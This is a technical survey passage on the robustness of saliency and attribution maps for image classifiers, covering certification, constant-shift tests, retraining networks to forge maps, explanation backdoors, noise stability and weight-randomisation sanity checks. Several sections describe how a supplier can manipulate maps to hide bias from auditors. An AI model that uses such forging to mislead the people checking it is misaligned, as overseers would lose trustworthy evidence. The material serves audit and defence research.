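Surviving known attacks doesn't prove that a map will survive the next one. Some researchers therefore look for certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the map. Earlier certificates gave one number per image, such as the smallest share of top-ranked pixels that must stay at the top. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately:

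1. Make 100 copies of the image with random noise and compute a map for each.
2. In each map, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it gets the same mark in more than 75% of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise, give no verdict.

With noise of standard deviation 0.15, there is 99.9% confidence that a certified pixel keeps its mark under any change to the image of total length up to 0.10. The guarantee covers the pixel's majority mark across noisy copies of the image, not the map that the method gives for the image itself.

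Anani and colleagues applied this to 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 photographs. In pixel-level maps, they could certify almost no pixels for the gradient, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients. LRP, with the common combination of the ε, z+ and zB rules, had by far the highest share of certified pixels among the methods based on backpropagation. Only RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the output, did better overall. Anani and colleagues did not test PatternAttribution, and they ran LRP only on the four convolutional networks.

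LRP leads here, but it was among the easiest methods to manipulate in the table from Rieger and Hansen. The results differ because the image changes differed in size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change with a total length of 0.10 is enough to shift about 650 of a photograph's 150,528 values by one brightness level out of 255. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels per value, which permits a total length of about 12, over 100 times as much. LRP maps can be stable under very small changes and still be manipulated by larger ones that people don't notice.

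A certified map can also be uninformative. When Anani and colleagues computed maps at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, the gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest certified shares on the convolutional networks, but both methods produced nearly constant grid patterns. In a test with four photographs of different classes arranged in a square, these maps were no better than chance at picking out the photograph that matched the class.

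## Can a change to the network replace the map without changing its predictions?

Someone who controls the network can adjust it once and change the maps of every image it classifies, while someone who attacks the maps through the images needs a new alteration for each one. Research on such model manipulation mostly concerns suppliers. A company whose classifier relies on something it shouldn't could send an auditor a version that produces reassuring maps.

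### Adding a constant to every image

The mildest change does not alter any weights. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant image m to every input and adjusted the first-layer biases to cancel it. A first-layer unit that received w · x + b now receives w · (x + m) + (b − w · m), which is the same number. All later activations, the scores and the gradient therefore stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the map should stay the same too, and call this requirement input invariance.

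Suppose we subtract 1 from both pixels in the small network's input, so that the image (2, 1) becomes (1, 0), and add 2 to the bias of h1 to compensate. The bias of h2 can stay the same because the two pixel changes cancel there. The score is still 2.5 and the gradient is still (0, 2). But gradient × input and LRP-0 change from (0, 2) to (0, 0), because the only pixel with a nonzero gradient now has the value 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline changes from (1, 1.5) to (0.5, 0).

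Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The original network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the altered one took values from −1 to 0, and both were 98.3% accurate. They also tried constants that differ from pixel to pixel, such as a checkered pattern.

| Method | Same constant for every pixel | Patterned constant |
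|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Map unchanged | Map unchanged |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Map unchanged | Map changes |
| LRP (Deep Taylor Decomposition with a root point of zero) | Map changes | Map changes |
| PatternAttribution (the same with a root point from the patterns) | Map unchanged | Map unchanged |

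The entry for guided backpropagation under a patterned constant follows from the algebra, since the method uses only the weights and which ReLUs are active. The black baseline passes the first test because the program takes the darkest value in the shifted dataset, so the baseline shifts with the images. It fails the second because it gives every pixel the same value and can't match a shift that varies from pixel to pixel.

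A patterned constant m can also be chosen to produce a particular map for one image. Gradient × input becomes the gradient times (x + m), so each entry of m can be set to the desired attribution divided by the gradient, minus the pixel's value. This works wherever the gradient isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the desired map for a digit. PatternAttribution was also robust to this shift.

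Kindermans and Schütt, who had also helped design PatternAttribution, explain its success by saying that patterns depend on covariances, which a constant can't change. This is true of the linear estimator, but the two-component estimator also responds to the pixels' averages, as the glare example showed. The maps on MNIST could have stayed unchanged because the program subtracted each pixel's average first or reused the first network's patterns.

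### Should the baseline move too?

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects that the test is unfair to the zero baseline because the black baseline moves with the data while the zero baseline stays fixed. In the small network, a baseline of (0, 0) after the shift represents the image that used to be (1, 1), so the new map is correct for a different baseline image. When Tan added 0.5 to every pixel and to the zero baseline, the map matched the original.

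Tan reports that the same remedy failed for a cross-shaped shift. Integrated Gradients can't be the cause, because if the image and baseline move together, their difference stays the same, and so does the gradient at every corresponding point on the line between them, whatever the shape of the shift. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make this invariance one of their axioms, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) likewise holds that a feature's zero point should not determine its attribution. The network may be the cause, since a convolutional layer has a single bias per filter, which can't cancel a shift that varies across the image.

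The objection holds for Integrated Gradients, where the user can choose the baseline, but it assumes that the user knows what zero means in the supplier's coding. Gradient × input and LRP-0 have no baseline for the user to adjust. LRP can avoid the problem by using the zB rule at the pixels. This rule depends only on how far each pixel is from its lowest and highest permitted values, and these limits shift along with the images.

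### Retraining the network to show other maps

A supplier can change the maps much more by training the network further. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) continued training three ImageNet networks to classify correctly, but added a penalty on maps that differed from what the attacker wanted. They targeted LRP, with the usual combination of the ε and αβ rules, and Grad-CAM.

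Three versions of the attack only had to make the maps uninformative. The fourth swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in composite pictures that contained both. The table shows how often each version succeeded against LRP, with the altered network's ImageNet accuracy in brackets. The success rates for the first three versions come from 10,000 validation images. The rate for the swap is for the elephant maps in 200 composites.

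| Goal | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – (72.4%) | – (76.1%) | – (74.4%) |
| Highlight the frame of the picture | 87.5% (71.8%) | 83.2% (73.0%) | 26.6% (72.5%) |
| Dim the highest-ranked pixels | 96.3% (71.6%) | 61.5% (73.7%) | 53.8% (72.3%) |
| Move the centre of mass | 99.9% (70.4%) | 63.3% (73.4%) | 51.9% (72.8%) |
| Swap elephant and fire truck | 94.5% (71.3%) | 34.0% (74.7%) | 0% (71.9%) |

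Heo and colleagues chose a separate success threshold for each goal, so the rows aren't comparable. They also computed these LRP maps at the last convolutional layer or block, where manipulation was easier than at the pixels. The swap carried over to the pixels for 97% of the elephant maps on VGG19, but only 11% on ResNet50.

The attacks reduced accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.1 percentage points. An auditor could notice such a loss only by comparing the altered network with the original.

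Heo and colleagues trained a DenseNet121 to dim the top pixels of its Grad-CAM maps. The altered network evidently still used much the same evidence as before, although its maps highlighted other parts of the image. To test whether the retraining had changed what the network used, which would make the new maps right, they removed parts of 10,000 images in the order given by the original maps. The confidence of the original and altered networks fell almost identically. Removing parts in the order given by the new maps lowered confidence less than removing them at random.

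Auditors can also use this result to check a map without the original network. If deleting the highlighted pixels hurts a prediction less than deleting random ones, something is wrong with the map. A subtler manipulation that leaves most of the important pixels in place could still pass this check. Heo and colleagues tried to expose or undo the attack by adding noise to the weights, but this had little effect on it.

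SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues could make its maps convincingly false only by accepting a drop of about 10 percentage points in VGG19's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five highest-scoring). They expected other methods that combine gradients from many points to be similarly resistant, but did not test Integrated Gradients.

### Why the predictions leave so much room

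*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) does test it, and also explains why such attacks are possible. Real images occupy a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, while almost any random combination of pixels looks like static. Training fixes the network's scores inside this region but does little to constrain how they change in directions that lead out of it.

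In images of handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixel is always black. If black is 0 and we add 100 times the corner pixel's value to a class score, the predictions for these images don't change, but the gradient map for that class gets a bright spot in the corner.

Anders and colleagues use a loan decision to show how this could hide discrimination. A bank scores applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. It adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 × income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender's share of the map falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

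For neural networks they prove a general version. Suppose the data region has d dimensions within a space of D pixels, and the maps are rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Then for any classifier whose derivatives have an upper limit, and for any target map, another classifier exists that gives the same scores throughout the data region and whose map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. The argument runs as follows:

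1. Choose coordinates so that the first d run along the data region and the other D − d lead out of it.
2. The scores on the data fix the derivatives in the first d directions. Each can differ from the target by at most 1.
3. The other derivatives can take any value without affecting the scores on the data, so set them equal to the target.
4. The total squared error is then at most d, and averaging over D coordinates gives d/D.

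The theorem covers the gradient, gradient × input and LRP with the ε rule. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and about 30 dimensions (the number Anders and colleagues use when estimating the region), the bound is 0.04. That permits a typical error of 0.2 on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee a convincing forgery. It also doesn't guarantee that a network of a given size can learn the altered function.

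The experiments fill both gaps, at least for small images. Anders and colleagues retrained networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, where they used VGG-16. They attacked the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, and LRP with the z+ rule, using the zB rule at the pixels. The target map showed the number 42. For every method and dataset, the new maps had an SSIM of about 0.8 with the target on images the network had not trained on.

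| Network | MNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.97% | 94.72% | 92.47% |
| Altered to fool the gradient | 98.84% | 94.58% | 91.77% |
| Altered to fool Integrated Gradients | 98.95% | 94.65% | 91.62% |
| Altered to fool LRP | 98.95% | 94.68% | 92.08% |

The losses are tiny on the greyscale images and reach almost a percentage point on CIFAR-10. In the paper's examples, one altered network produced the 42 in its gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients maps, so comparing these maps would not reveal the alteration. Integrated Gradients also depends on the dim images along the line from the baseline to the input, which may lie outside the data region too.

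A forged gradient map is accurate in one sense, since brightening the corner pixel does make the altered digit classifier's score jump. The map misleads because readers take it to describe how the network tells one real digit from another.

Even in a network that nobody has manipulated, training does not determine the gradient in directions that lead away from the data. Anders and colleagues therefore regard the gradient in those directions as essentially random, and as a source of the noise in ordinary maps.

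### Projecting the map onto the data

The proposed remedy, tangent-space projection, removes the part of the gradient that points out of the data region. In the bank example, the outward direction is (0, 0.4, −1). Removing it from either the original or the manipulated gradient leaves about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03), so gender again has the largest component.

With images, the user first has to find the directions in which the data vary. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues looked up each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. The projected maps of the original and altered networks then looked very similar and were less noisy than ordinary maps. On FashionMNIST, an attacker who knew about the projection and trained against it was much less successful.

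The method of neighbours failed on CIFAR-10. The training images closest to a given photograph were different pictures, not slight variations of it, so a surface through them gives little information about small changes to the photograph. For each class, Anders and colleagues instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. Changing the code slightly shows which changes to the image are plausible. This approach took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

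Both approaches are harder on ImageNet. A standard ImageNet photograph has about 50 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and the training photographs of a class have to cover every breed, pose and background. Anders and colleagues say the estimate is challenging and takes a lot of computation at that scale, and they leave it to future work.

Projection also discards accurate information about the network. If a scanner fault or tampering could make the corner pixel of a digit bright, a user would want to know that the network responds to that pixel.

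### What about guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution?

Neither Heo and colleagues nor Anders and colleagues attacked guided backpropagation or PatternAttribution. The constant shift, which was not designed to make PatternAttribution fail, appears to be the only published test of that method on a changed network.

The bank's classifier shows that changing the weights can change both methods' attributions. It has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation returns the forged gradient. PatternAttribution multiplies the weights by a pattern estimated from the data. The pattern stays the same because every applicant's score does, but the bank has changed the weights. If gender and income are independent and vary equally, the multipliers go from about (0.99, 0.01, 0) to (0.99, 48.8, −48.8). PatternNet, which uses the pattern without the weights, would not change. It is unknown how far this carries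 over to deep networks, because retraining can also change the patterns of their hidden units.

### Maps that turn false only on a signal

If an altered network's maps all look odd, an auditor might notice by comparing them with those of an independently trained network. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, show that a network can instead behave normally until a particular mark, or trigger, appears in the image. They trained such networks on CIFAR-10 and tested the gradient, Grad-CAM and a variant of Grad-CAM that takes its weights from LRP.

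In the simplest case, the trigger was meant to change only the map, but it also lowered accuracy. On ordinary images, the altered networks were between 90.9% and 91.8% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the original network. On images with the trigger, accuracy fell to between 81.6% and 89.3%, depending on which attribution method was attacked.

In a second version, the trigger also changed the prediction, while the map highlighted something else. At least 99.6% of marked images received the attacker's chosen class, again with little loss on ordinary images. A third version changed the prediction but kept the original map, so the map did not reveal the change. The gradient was the hardest of the three methods to control discreetly, because its maps for unmarked images differed most from the originals.

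These results undercut the expectation, described by Noppel and Wressnegger in *SoK*, that attribution maps would help uncover attacks such as hidden triggers. An attacker who takes the map into account when training the network can use the map to hide the attack.

Later work has concentrated on defences. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a batch-normalisation defence against trigger-based false maps. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) trains networks whose class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, highlight the edges of the image. It traces this vulnerability to explaining one class score in isolation and proposes a map based on the model's full decision. Neither defence addresses the four methods compared here.

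### What a map is worth in an audit

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that where the law requires explanations, maps that a supplier can manipulate are not trustworthy evidence. Heo and colleagues describe how this could happen with an income classifier whose LRP map gave high importance to race and sex. Retraining removed both from the map and left accuracy essentially unchanged. A regulator who received only the retrained network could not tell from the map that the bias was still there. In 2025, Pachl, Langer and colleagues, some of whom work at the German testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, raised the vulnerability of explanation methods as a security concern in *A View on Vulnerabilites*.

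A map that highlights race is still a good reason to investigate its supplier, who would have little reason to forge such a map. A harmless-looking map is weak evidence of innocence, because a dishonest supplier could produce one too.

Testing the network's behaviour is a better way to rule out bias than inspecting its map. In the loan example, changing an applicant's gender moves the score by 1.8 both before and after the bank's manipulation, so an auditor who makes that change and reruns the model will detect the bias whatever the map looks like.

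The altered cases have to be realistic, though. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, which probe a model with artificial inputs. The attackers built a model that discriminates on real data but not on inputs that look artificial, so the explanations didn't reveal the discrimination. Greying out part of a photograph could make an audit detectable in the same way.

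Detecting manipulation also depends on access to the system. According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), users who could only query a company's system needed an impractically large number of queries to detect manipulated explanations. An auditor with the weights can run the deletion check, and one with the training data can also project the maps or train a second network from scratch. The second network won't have the same weights, but if its maps consistently highlight something that the supplier's maps never do, that is a reason to question the supplier.

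## Which maps stay stable when the image is slightly noisy?

Cameras add random noise to photographs, so a map can change even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) measured this effect for five methods. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images, and calculated the correlation (PCC) between the maps before and after. The noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, or about 6 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column is for a second network, which they trained to have more stable maps.

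| Method | Ordinary network | Network trained for stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Even much weaker noise disturbed the ordinary network's gradient map. At 0.5% of the range, just over one brightness level, the correlation was 0.73.

The LRP figure applies only to the z+ rule, with the zB rule at the pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues summed the absolute values of the three colour channels, which hides changes of sign. This doesn't affect their LRP maps, which have no negative values, but it may affect the other methods' scores. They tested only one small architecture and left out PatternAttribution. Stability under random noise doesn't imply resistance to attack, since attackers replaced the maps of all these methods.

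The small network shows how the differences can arise. Suppose x2 stays at 1 and noise lowers x1 from 1.51 to 1.49, which switches h2 off. The last column gives the length of the change in the map divided by 0.02, the length of the change in the image.

| Method | Map at (1.51, 1) | Map at (1.49, 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 71 |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0 | (0, 2) | (1.49, 1) | 90 |
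| Integrated Gradients | (1.48, 1.02) | (1.49, 1) | 1.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| LRP with the z+ rule | (1.50, 1.00) | (1.49, 1) | 0.7 |

Integrated Gradients is stable here because h2 is active on only the last 2% of the line from the baseline to the input. Guided backpropagation and the z+ rule are stable because they leave out h2 entirely, so their stability isn't necessarily a strength.

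### Do other measurements give the same order?

Another common measure is based on the ratio in the table. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, search the neighbourhood of an image for the point where this ratio is largest. Sarpong and Commey list a fixed upper limit on the ratio among the proposed axioms. The gradient of a ReLU network generally has no such limit, because the ratio grows without bound as two points approach a corner from opposite sides.

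Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied their search to 100 handwritten digits and seven methods, including the gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and LRP with the ε rule. Small changes to the digits changed all the maps considerably, LIME's the most. Perturbing a photograph of a bull mastiff lowered the probability of the correct class only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but made the gradient map look very different. These experiments can't confirm the z+ rule's high score, because they tested LRP with the ε rule, which behaves much like gradient × input in a ReLU network when its constant is small.

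The stability of LRP maps depends heavily on the propagation rule. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the map over several slightly altered copies of the image, so lower values mean more stable maps. On ResNet-50, it was 1.45 for the gradient, 1.25 for LRP with the ε rule and 0.63 for LRP with the γ rule. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it was 1.29 for the gradient, 0.30 for LRP with the γ rule and 0.17 for LRP with the αβ rule (α = 2, β = 1).

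The αβ rule was the most stable of these rules, but it was worse than the γ rule at finding objects. On ViT-B/16, it placed 51% of its attribution inside the object's outline, compared with 64% for the γ rule. However, the researchers had tuned the γ rule's settings for finding objects and kept the αβ rule's settings fixed.

Like Dombrowski and colleagues, Anani and colleagues found LRP stable, but they could certify almost no pixels for guided backpropagation. They used stronger noise and larger networks, and they also measured stability differently. A few bright pixels can dominate a correlation, while certification counts every pixel equally. If noise leaves the bright outlines in place but reorders the faint pixels between them, the correlation can stay high while most pixels fail certification.

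Distance-based measures of stability divide the change in the map by the change in the image, so doubling every value in a map doubles the ratio without changing the picture. Martino and Tschiatschek avoid this by rescaling each map to length 1. They then try ten random changes to the image, compute the ratio for each, and report the largest. The rescaling makes methods with different units comparable, but ten random changes can easily miss the worst case.

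### Training the network for stability

Dombrowski and colleagues got the higher scores in their table by changing how they trained the network. Their approach follows from their bound on how much the gradient can change between two images. This bound is proportional to the largest size of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

A single softplus unit shows what determines its size. If the unit has weights w and sharpness β, its Hessian is at most β/4 · ‖w‖². Halving the weights therefore cuts the limit to a quarter, and halving β cuts it in half. In a deep network, the corresponding limit depends on the weights of all the layers. This suggests three remedies:

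- **Weight decay** shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.
- **Softplus activations** replace the sharp corners of the ReLUs with smooth bends.
- **A Hessian penalty** adds ζ · ‖H‖² to the training loss, where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian and ζ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the penalty ‖H‖² directly would take too long. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its Hessian H has over 9 million entries, and computing them takes 3,072 backward passes. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the penalty using a random vector v with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ‖Hv‖² over many such vectors equals ‖H‖², and computing Hv takes only one backward pass beyond the ordinary gradient. A single random vector gave an error of about 6%. The penalty needs softplus activations, because the second derivatives of a ReLU network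 are zero almost everywhere.

The table shows the effect of adding the remedies one after another.

| Training | Correlation of gradient maps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.32 | 85.8% |
| Weight decay | 0.45 | 88.6% |
| + softplus (β = 10) | 0.49 | 88.8% |
| + Hessian penalty (ζ = 10⁻⁶) | 0.73 | 88.2% |
| + stronger penalty (ζ = 10⁻³) | 0.90 | 84.8% |

The first Hessian penalty made the largest difference and reduced accuracy only slightly. The network with all three remedies was more accurate than the original, because moderate weight decay also improves predictions. Making the penalty a thousand times stronger raised the correlation further but lowered accuracy by over 3 percentage points.

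Softplus activations don't guarantee smoothness by themselves. A network with β = 1 computes the same function as one with β = 10 if its first-layer weights are ten times as large and its last-layer weights a tenth as large. Training could therefore undo the smoothing, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that it didn't.

The remedies also worked against noise from a Laplace distribution. When the noise instead turned a few pixels fully black or white, softplus activations and the Hessian penalty helped less.

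Unlike β-smoothing, these remedies smooth the network that makes the predictions, so the map and the predictions come from the same network. Training mattered about as much as the choice of method. Integrated Gradients scored 0.82 on the network with all three remedies, higher than guided backpropagation's 0.78 on the ordinary network.

### Protecting the highest-ranked pixels

People mostly look at the brightest parts of a map, and a small overall change can alter which parts are brightest. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two altered maps of the same image. The one closer to the original in total distance kept only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the other kept 92%.

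Whether two pixels swap places depends on the gap between their attributions as well as on how fast the attributions change. If the derivatives at two pixels are 0.30 and 0.29, a tiny change can reverse their order, but if they are 0.30 and 0.10, it takes a larger one. Chen and colleagues average the gap along lines from the image to nearby images and call the result thickness. For images within a distance ε, they estimate that it is at least

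gap − (ε/2) · ‖Hi − Hj‖,

where Hi and Hj are the rows of the Hessian for the two pixels. A Hessian penalty reduces only the second term. Their training method, R2ET, also rewards large gaps between the top k pixels and the rest. A faster version, R2ET-mm, compares only pixels ranked close to the cut-off.

The table shows, for differently trained networks, the percentage of a gradient map's top 50 pixels that stayed in the top 50 under an attack designed to push them out. The MNIST network compares two handwritten digits, and the CIFAR-10 network classifies single images.

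| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 66.5% |
| Weight decay | 59.1% | 64.2% |
| Softplus | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Training on attacked maps | 56.0% | 61.6% |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 85.2% | 77.1% |
| R2ET | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| R2ET-mm | 85.3% | 78.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a Hessian penalty alone is insufficient. Their bank data support this, since the penalty kept 78% of the top features in place, while rewarding the gaps alone kept 100%. On the two image datasets, though, the best version of R2ET beat the penalty by less than one percentage point. Weight decay and softplus hardly helped on images, although both had made maps more stable under random noise. Training on attacked maps may have given weak results because Chen and colleagues used a single-step attack during training to save time.

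R2ET needs some caution because it trains the network to produce a certain kind of map, as dishonest suppliers do when they manipulate a network. The network could learn larger gaps without changing what it uses to tell real images apart. However, Chen and colleagues checked their maps with three measures of faithfulness and found them faithful.

### Networks trained to resist wrong predictions

The gradients of the adversarially trained, robust networks in *SAM* changed much less under noise, even though adversarial training aims to keep predictions correct and places no requirement on the maps.

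Adversarial training also tends to make the maps match the object better. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet architectures on 2,000 photographs. With adversarial training, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP located the main object significantly better. Grad-CAM and methods that hide parts of the image showed no such improvement. The study did not measure how stable the maps were.

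Adversarial training reduces accuracy much more than the remedies of Dombrowski and colleagues do, as the robust networks in *SAM* showed. Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary and altered photographs avoided this loss, but the maps were no better than those of the fully adversarially trained network.

Training a network to produce certain maps can also make its predictions more robust. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to have small gradients that pointed in the same direction as the maps of an adversarially trained network, and these networks were better at resisting attacks. Small gradients help because they limit how much a slight change to the image can change the output. The direction seems to matter too, since the method outperformed one that only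 made gradients smaller. It isn't a practical defence, because it needs an already robust network to supply the maps.

### When should the map change?

Stable maps score better on all these measures, but a correct map has to change if the network starts using different evidence. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this problem in 2018 and suggested that someone debugging a network should want to see everything that influenced the output, including unstable responses to background noise. Someone who wants to understand what the network has learned about the world may prefer a map of only the evidence the network uses consistently, and this map may need to be more stable than the network itself.

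Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that in common tests, instability in the network is mistaken for a flaw in the attribution method. A network can give different scores to two images that look the same to a person. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the images after random changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value, and 85% after changes of up to 0.06. A map that stayed the same in such cases could be wrong. The objection also applies to the comparison by Dombrowski and colleagues, who averaged over the complete test set, including any images whose prediction changed. However, they chose noise levels that reduced accuracy only mildly.

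Kiourti and colleagues count two images as similar only if their pixels are close and their scores for the predicted class differ by at most δ. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the original image's map and the maps of similar images, so lower values mean greater stability. They generate the similar images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They train a new generative adversarial network for each original image, using about 1,500 copies of that image, and add loss terms for the score and the predicted class.

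OSR was tested on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with an accurate and an inaccurate network for each dataset. It ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, but an older sensitivity measure did not. On CIFAR-10, the older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate one. On the X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third to last. Under OSR, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were among the less stable methods, although they scored well on a test of faithfulness. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but scored lowest on the faithfulness test.

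The objection is sound, but OSR only partly solves the problem. Kiourti and colleagues used δ = 5 for the images they show. If the other scores stay the same, a drop of 5 in one class score divides the odds of that class against any other by about 148. The loss function printed in the paper also conflicts with the definition. Its penalty reaches zero only when the score has dropped by at least δ, so it pushes the score away from the original value instead of keeping it close.

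Keeping the score exactly constant wouldn't be enough either. The gradient map correctly jumps where h2 switches off in the small network, even if the score stays the same, but OSR would count this jump as a fault.

OSR's consistent ranking is also weaker evidence than it seems. The definition doesn't rescale the maps, so a method whose maps have small values has an advantage on every network. And if a method's maps hardly depend on the network, they can stay stable whether or not the network is accurate.

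## Do the stable maps depend on what the network has learned?

Guided backpropagation and the z+ rule gave the most stable maps under noise, but a map can be stable because it ignores much of the network. Researchers check for this by replacing trained weights with random ones. If the map stays the same, it doesn't depend on what the network learned in those weights.

### Replacing the weights layer by layer

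*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this parameter randomisation test. The main version, cascading randomisation, randomises the layers one by one from the top down, computing a new map after each, until the whole network is random. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained. A companion test trains a second network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of a normally trained network.

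Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, and also tested small networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST. They compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM), by the similarity of edge directions, and by rank correlation, which compares how the pixels rank rather than their values. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every average was close to 0.

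Randomising the upper layers hardly changed the guided backpropagation maps. The first version of the paper also stated that the maps didn't depend on any of the weights. Sixt and colleagues obtained different maps and confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the maps identical even when the lower layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues then published a correction. The maps still hardly depend on the upper layers, but randomising the lower layers distorts them. Even so, the map from a completely random network looks much like the input photograph, as the image-recovery theory predicts.

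Edges can also appear in the gradient map of an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter and a ReLU at every position, then sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on. This pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is constant there. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient can change with it.

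### Signed values and Integrated Gradients

An earlier workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, also criticised Integrated Gradients. On MNIST, the rank correlation between the method's maps for trained and randomised networks stayed close to 1. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) traced this result to two choices in the workshop paper's analysis.

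The first choice was to include black pixels. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline their attribution is exactly zero for any network. The workshop paper took absolute values, so these pixels tied for the lowest rank in both maps. If 80% of the pixels tie like this, the rank correlation is about 0.98 even when the rest are in random order. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer.

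The second choice was to take absolute values at all. Even if the gradient is random, bright pixels tend to have large absolute values, because the method multiplies the gradient by each pixel's change from the baseline. Multiplying the digits by random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.42, which accounts for the remaining correlation. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to 0, and parts of an "8" switched from positive to negative as the network became random.

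Sundararajan and Taly conclude only that this experiment failed to show that Integrated Gradients is untrustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* addresses their objection by reporting rank correlations with and without absolute values. The objection matters for anyone who looks only at brightness, because an unsigned map from a random network can still look like a noisy copy of the digit. It doesn't defend the z+ rule, whose attributions for a given class all have the same sign.

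### Maps for the true class and a random class

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in several other methods that modify backpropagation. They used 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each photograph they computed one map for the true class and another for a class chosen at random, without changing any weights.

The two maps were nearly identical (SSIM very close to 1) under the z+ rule, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution. Methods that kept class information had SSIM values between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same.

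Randomising the layers from the top down divided the methods in the same way as the class comparison. For the methods that had failed that comparison, the similarity between the original and new maps stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had been randomised. A random last layer can turn a positive score negative, and the z+ rule then reverses the sign of the entire map. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and kept the higher similarity.

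They suggest two reasons why few people had noticed. First, nobody has a correct map to compare with, so it is easy to blame the network for a strange one. Second, most images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show a single object, so a map that highlights the object looks right whichever class the user selected.

### Why the z+ rule loses the class

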